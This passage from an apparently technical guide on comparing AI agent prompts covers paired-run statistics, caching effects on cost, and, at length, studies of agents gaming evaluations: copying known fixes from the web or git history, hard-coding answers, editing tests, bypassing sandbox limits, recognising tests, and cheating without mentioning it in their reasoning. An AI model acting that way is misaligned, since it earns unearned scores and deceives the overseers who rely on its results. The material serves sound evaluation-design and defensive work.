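Runs can also influence one another without communicating. Suppose the team runs the 200 tasks in ten batches of 20, and a slow provider makes B's longer runs time out in some batches. The differences within a batch then tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the standard error goes from 3.4 points to about 5.9. Running both prompts in every batch prevents a systematic advantage but doesn't remove this uncertainty. The team can account for it by treating each batch as one observation, although ten observations give only a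 rough estimate.

Yang and colleagues found a less obvious form of interference in measurements of cost. A server can store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, and providers charge less for this cached text. The researchers ran several variants side by side, some of which began with identical text, so a later request could cost less because the server had already processed that text for another variant.

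This made one variant look much cheaper than it was. Based on the server's records, giving the agent extra code appeared to raise the cost by 8%. The increase was 36% when the researchers counted only text that each run could have cached for itself, and 29% in a separate test with each variant on its own server.

The same could easily happen to the reproduction team, because prompt B is prompt A plus an instruction. Running the prompts together is still right for comparing success rates, since caching shouldn't systematically favour either prompt's answers. To compare costs, the team should count only the cache reuse within each run, or measure a sample of runs on separate servers.

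### Amazon's six pairs of training runs

The six pairs of training runs that Yan and colleagues used to compare their original and modified grading systems show how uncertain a careful comparison can remain. After 150 training steps, each model attempted 112 new tasks eight times. The modified system's score minus the original's was, in percentage points:

**−5.25, 0.00, −1.12, −3.24, −2.34, −2.01**

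The mean of the six differences is −2.33 points, with a 95% interval from −4.22 to −0.43. The calculation uses only those six values, even though the 12 models made 10,752 attempts in total. Random variation in a model's training affects all of its attempts, so more attempts can't replace more training runs.

The interval excludes zero, but an exact test gives *p* = 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The exact test assumes that if the systems were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. All five non-zero differences are negative. The chance that five coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is the smallest value the test can give with five non-zero differences. The interval also assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check with six numbers. The evidence that scores fell is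 fairly strong, but not conclusive.

The researchers planned in advance to run at least four pairs, and to add a fifth and sixth only if both runs in the pair started by a deadline. Both extra pairs were under way before anyone read a result. The intervals after four and five pairs still included zero, so the final result would have been much less convincing if the researchers had kept adding pairs until the interval excluded zero.

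Because the researchers made several changes at once, the models also learned from different data. The original system's models got 2.5% of their graded results from three tasks that the modified system excluded. To find out which change mattered, the researchers would need to vary the changes separately in more training runs.

### A published comparison of context strategies

*Context Has a Price* uses much of this procedure to test whether adding useful code to an agent's prompt, or removing old command output from it, saves money. Yang and colleagues made more than 20,000 runs with seven open models. Before each experiment, they wrote down the tasks, variants and main tests in dated internal records. These records weren't in a public registry, so outsiders have less assurance that the plans came first.

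All variants of a task shared the same seed. The researchers averaged repeated runs and compared variants task by task. They calculated intervals with a bootstrap, which draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. They did this 2,000 times. Because most experiments included several main tests, they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

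Cost was *U* + *cC* + *pO*, where *U*, *C* and *O* are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens. The prices of a cached input token (*c*) and an output token (*p*) are relative to the price of an uncached input token. The researchers mostly compared *c* = 0.1, a 90% discount for cached input, with *c* = 1, no discount.

A search tool selected code that seemed relevant to the bug and added it to the prompt. On 219 previously unused tasks, this reduced the agent's reading and searching commands by 26% but raised the cost by 42% with the cache discount. The success rate didn't change, and the interval lay within the researchers' chosen equivalence margin of 5 points. In another experiment, random code of the same length didn't reduce searching, so the reduction came from the code's relevance.

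On another 201 new tasks, the agent kept only its ten latest command outputs. Without a cache discount, this cut costs by 19% for one model and 25% for another. With the discount, it raised them by 116% and 87%, respectively, because the server can't reuse its work on any part of the conversation that comes after removed output.

If the agent removes *B* tokens and the server has to reprocess the *S* tokens after them, the removal gives a net saving over the *R* remaining requests when *RcB* > (1 − *c*)*S*. For example, at *c* = 0.1, removing 1,000 tokens with 5,000 after them gives a net saving only if more than 45 requests remain. This assumes that the agent's actions stay the same, but agents sometimes took extra steps to recover the removed content.

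The researchers also tested a variant that removed old output only when this formula predicted a saving. With the discount, it cost 2.8% and 1.8% more than removing nothing, but the upper limits of the intervals were 8.3% and 11.4%. Both exceeded the 5% margin set in advance, so the researchers didn't claim that the variant was no more expensive.

The cost results are stronger than the success-rate results. The scoring used the files left at the end of a run rather than the patch the agent submitted, and an audit of related runs found that the two differed in a quarter of cases. Yang and colleagues warn that this discrepancy matters for differences of a few points. All the models were open and ran on local servers, mostly with extended reasoning turned off, so the percentages may not apply to commercial agents.

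## How an agent's own behaviour can spoil the comparison

Prompt B can score higher for the wrong reason even if the team has matched every condition and made enough runs to rule out chance. Its agent may have found the published number instead of computing it, or changed something the grader relied on. It may also have recognised that it was being tested and worked differently than it would for a researcher. Identical sandboxes give the agent the same opportunities to do these things under both prompts, but one prompt may lead it to do them more often.

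### Finding the answer instead of working it out

When a task comes from past work, somebody has already solved it, and the solution may be in the project's history, in a leftover file or online. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how often agents use such solutions. The study comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer.

An auditing model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real bugs that programmers later fixed. The auditor saw the bug report and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it extracted the fix from the project's git history, which still included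 later changes.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter sandbox. It replaced the project's history with a single starting entry until scoring, and blocked network access except to package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of Opus 4.8's original 87 points, yet it lost only 14 when retrieval was blocked, so it could apparently solve most of those bugs itself. Some of the loss may also come from blocking legitimate uses of the web, so the drop only roughly measures how much copying raised the score.

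On another set of bugs, SWE-bench Multilingual, the stricter sandbox changed the order of the models:

| Model | Ordinary sandbox | Stricter sandbox | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (maximum reasoning) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the ordinary sandbox but trailed it by 4.5 in the stricter one. Using the same sandbox for both models didn't prevent this reversal, because both had the same access to the answers and Composer gained more from it. Jain gives no margins of error, and Composer's lead over GPT-5.4 was negligible to begin with. But the result is more believable because it counts against Cursor's own model.

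The wording of a prompt matters too. Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping, and prompt B also asks for extra work. Suppose each prompt leads to a genuine reproduction on 104 of the 200 tasks, but on 12 others B's agent, while looking for the raw data, opens an analysis notebook that still displays its last results and reports the number it finds there. B then scores 116 and leads by 6 percentage points, though its analysis was no better.

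Agents take similar shortcuts on research tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, then used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which poses web research questions, agents found the official answer online in eight cases, in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published computational results, some wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests.

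The scaffold can also leak answers. Kapoor and colleagues used one from a benchmark's official repository that gave the model worked examples that included test tasks. They discovered this only by searching the transcripts, after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and discarded all of that scaffold's results. Without the search, they would have credited the scaffold with an advantage that came from showing the model test tasks.

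*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUTOMAT, a benchmark that keeps evaluation material out of the agent's reach. It has 85 claims from materials science papers. For each one, the software copies the claim, the paper and any code or data the agent may use into a temporary sandbox. The other files, including a step-by-step procedure written by experts, stay outside. The researchers also remove links in the papers that might lead to the answer. After the run, a separate evaluator agent receives the experts' procedure, inspects the log and output files, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

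AUTOMAT's agents can see the result they are supposed to reach, because the claim states it. A matching number is therefore weak evidence, and the evaluator has to judge the method too. It found that agents had reasoned circularly, by copying values from the paper or tuning their analysis until the result matched, in 4.7% to 22.4% of runs, depending on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 9.4% of runs (eight) in Claude Code and 4.7% (four) in the researchers' own scaffold. That difference is only suggestive, because the counts are small and the evaluator's labels agreed only moderately with those of human experts.

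The reproduction team withholds the published number, but it should also search the image and data folders for that number, clear saved results from notebooks and remove the project's history. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, once found that agents had discovered a solution in a configuration file it had accidentally left in the environment. Agents can also get answers from package servers. In two of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs, OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix, which can be as simple as installing the latest package. Even the team's disconnected mirror could supply a package that contains a paper's published results.

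### Changing what the grader relies on

The separate grading sandbox, with its tests restored from a clean copy, guards against changes the agent made to the tests or the tools that run them. An agent can make such changes innocently, for example by editing a test to suit its own code.

In CAISI's evaluations, five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't affect their scores because the software restored the originals before grading. Restoring tests doesn't help if the agent writes code that passes them without fixing the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks this way, which would give it about one unearned percentage point in a comparison. CAISI found no such cases among the other models it checked.

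*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, copies the marking criteria into the agent's container only after the agent has stopped. It ends any processes the agent left running, ignores instruction files in the agent's folder and isolates the grading tools from that folder. Like cleaning a sandbox for reuse, these steps work only for leftovers the developers anticipate.

A fresh sandbox avoids that problem, but the grader usually has to run the agent's code, which can then interfere with the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the expected answers and the final decision outside the grading sandbox. The sandbox returns only the values that the agent's code produced, and a trusted program outside it compares them with the answers. A microVM can't replace this separation, because the agent's code can influence its own grade without escaping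 if the benchmark allows it.

The researchers converted 180 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this design. They then graded the same attempts with their system and with the original graders, which agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Twelve of the 18 disagreements arose because the agent had changed or added test files. Ten of those involved GPT 6.1 Sol and two Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the problem affected the two models unequally, though it occurred in only about 1.5% of GPT's attempts. Changing or adding tests doesn't always help the agent, since some of the added tests didn't compile.

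A secure grader will still pass bad work if the test is weak. Houlamy and colleagues found that the original tests for at least 34 of the 180 tasks accepted work that didn't solve the task. The reproduction team's grader has a similar weakness, because a script that merely prints a number the agent found somewhere will print the same number in the grading sandbox.

The team can check for this by running the script again on altered data, such as a copy with a random tenth of the rows removed. An average or a regression coefficient should change slightly. If it stays the same to the last digit, somebody should read the script. This check also detects a script that prints a number the model memorized in training, which no sandbox can prevent. It won't detect an agent that tried several analyses until one produced the memorized number.

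### Recognising the test

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that an agent in one of the UK institute's sandboxes identified the person who had deployed it, after being asked to find out what it could about its situation. AISI is concerned that an agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently, or even perform badly on purpose. Removing every identifying detail may not solve this, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

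That agent had instructions to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would notice during ordinary work. But an agent can also notice by accident. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug using the copy of the program installed in the sandbox. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and became more inclined to search for the solution than to write one.

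*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If the agent will do the same kind of task in real use, the task will arouse the same suspicion there, so the test remains a reasonable guide. Suspicion caused by the environment is more of a problem because it disappears when the agent leaves the sandbox.

One prompt may also expose the agent to such clues more often than the other. Suppose the sandbox has an oddly tidy data folder, and prompt B makes the agent examine that folder more closely. If suspicion makes the agent more careful, B will get credit for care that the agent wouldn't take in a researcher's ordinary, messy folder.

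### A closed sandbox or a realistic one

Blocking the network stops an agent from looking up the answer, but it also stops the agent from reading documentation that a researcher would allow. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe the two goals in conflict here: internal validity, which means that a score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure, and external validity, which means that the ability carries over to real use. Closing the sandbox usually improves internal validity but can reduce external validity.

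Code can pass a test and still be poor. Kirgis and colleagues cite research finding that the software's maintainers wouldn't accept half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. A reproduction script could likewise give the correct number but be too confusing for anyone to check.

How much network access to block depends on what agents use it for. In CAISI's evaluations, they mostly used it to install packages. CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline, but to allow package installation and certain approved sites in its cybersecurity evaluations. For the reproduction tasks, blocking access to the published number brings the test closer to its purpose, because a looked-up result is no use to a researcher who wants an independent reproduction. But blocking documentation makes the test less realistic. Saving the documentation of common packages in the image would restore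 some realism without opening the network.

### When a difference carries over to real use

The team could reply that it only wants to know which prompt is better, so it doesn't matter if the sandbox makes both scores too low. This is often right. Let *R*(A) and *R*(B) be the prompts' success rates in real use, and let *h*(A) and *h*(B) be the amounts by which the sandbox changes them. The test then measures:

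**[*R*(B) − *R*(A)] + [*h*(B) − *h*(A)]**

If the sandbox changes both rates equally, the second bracket is zero. Suppose prompt A succeeds on 50% of tasks in real use and prompt B on 60%. If the sandbox lowers each rate by 8 points, the scores are 42% and 52%, and B still leads by 10 points.

The reply fails when the sandbox affects the variants differently. If B's second analysis often needs documentation that the sandbox blocks, B might lose 17 points while A loses 8. The scores are then 42% and 43%, and the team will probably conclude that B isn't worth the extra time. A tight memory limit can hide a real advantage in the same way. Access to answers can cause the opposite error by raising one variant's score more than the other's, as it did for Composer.

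Comparisons between models are probably easier to spoil than comparisons between prompts, because models differ in how they react to restrictions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed sandbox restrictions. Blocking web searches would therefore affect the two families differently.

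Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, so a team can't assume that they do. AISI found no link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, cites a study with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. The tasks were different, so both findings may be right.

### What transcripts reveal

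Transcripts show which files the agent opened, which sites it visited and which tests it edited, so reviewing them can uncover many of these problems. With 400 runs, the team will need language models to do most of the reading. CAISI combines the judgments of several reviewing models and has people check what they flag. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating.

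Jain's auditor didn't know whether a run had passed, whereas CAISI told its reviewers because they had trouble working it out. When comparing variants, hiding which prompt a run used is more important than hiding whether it passed. The team should remove the prompt from each transcript, and reviewers should check every successful run of both prompts against a rule written beforehand. The agent's behaviour may still reveal the prompt, but this at least prevents reviewers from treating one prompt more strictly from the start.

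Suppose the agent copied the answer in 14 of prompt B's 116 successes and 4 of prompt A's 104. Counting those runs as failures leaves B with 102 successes and A with 100, so B's lead shrinks from 6 points to 1. This may overcorrect, because an agent that copies an answer might have been able to work it out, as Opus 4.8 apparently often could. A better fix is to remove the leaked material and rerun both prompts on the affected tasks.

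Transcripts can also show whether the sandbox is holding one variant back. Kapoor and colleagues searched transcripts from three benchmarks and found that agents met at least one environmental obstacle, such as a missing file or unavailable package, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. If prompt B's failures contain many more of these obstacles than prompt A's, *h*(A) and *h*(B) probably differ.

Some behaviour leaves little trace. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitoring model may miss cases. Asking the agent isn't reliable either, since the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the team can't conclude from a transcript that the agent noticed nothing.

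### Testing in a second environment

To check whether the sandbox favours one prompt, the team can run both prompts in an environment closer to real use and see whether B's lead changes. One way to build such an environment is from records of real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares simulated use with traditional tests, using three measures of how far GPT-5.2 recognised an evaluation. In the simulations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use, much closer than in the traditional tests. With a gap of up to that size, the model could still behave differently in simulated and actual use.

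A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) looks for this by having the model itself distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. If the model can do this reliably, the test differs from real use in ways it can detect, though that doesn't prove that it changes its behaviour as a result.

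The reproduction team could build its second environment from colleagues' unpublished results. Those answers aren't online, so the team can allow more network access without letting the agent look them up, and the agent can work in a copy of an ordinary project folder. But the code is still untrusted and could upload the unpublished data, so the team should use results whose data isn't sensitive and keep the list of approved sites short.

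Measuring a change in B's lead takes many runs. Even if the team repeats all 200 original tasks in a more realistic environment, random variation between runs adds a variance of about 0.20 per task in each environment. The standard error of the change is then at least √(0.40/200), or 4.5 points. The team could probably detect that a 15-point lead had vanished, but not that the sandbox had added 3 points to it. With only 20 or 30 unpublished results, the team would learn very little from the scores and more from reading the transcripts from the two environments side by side.
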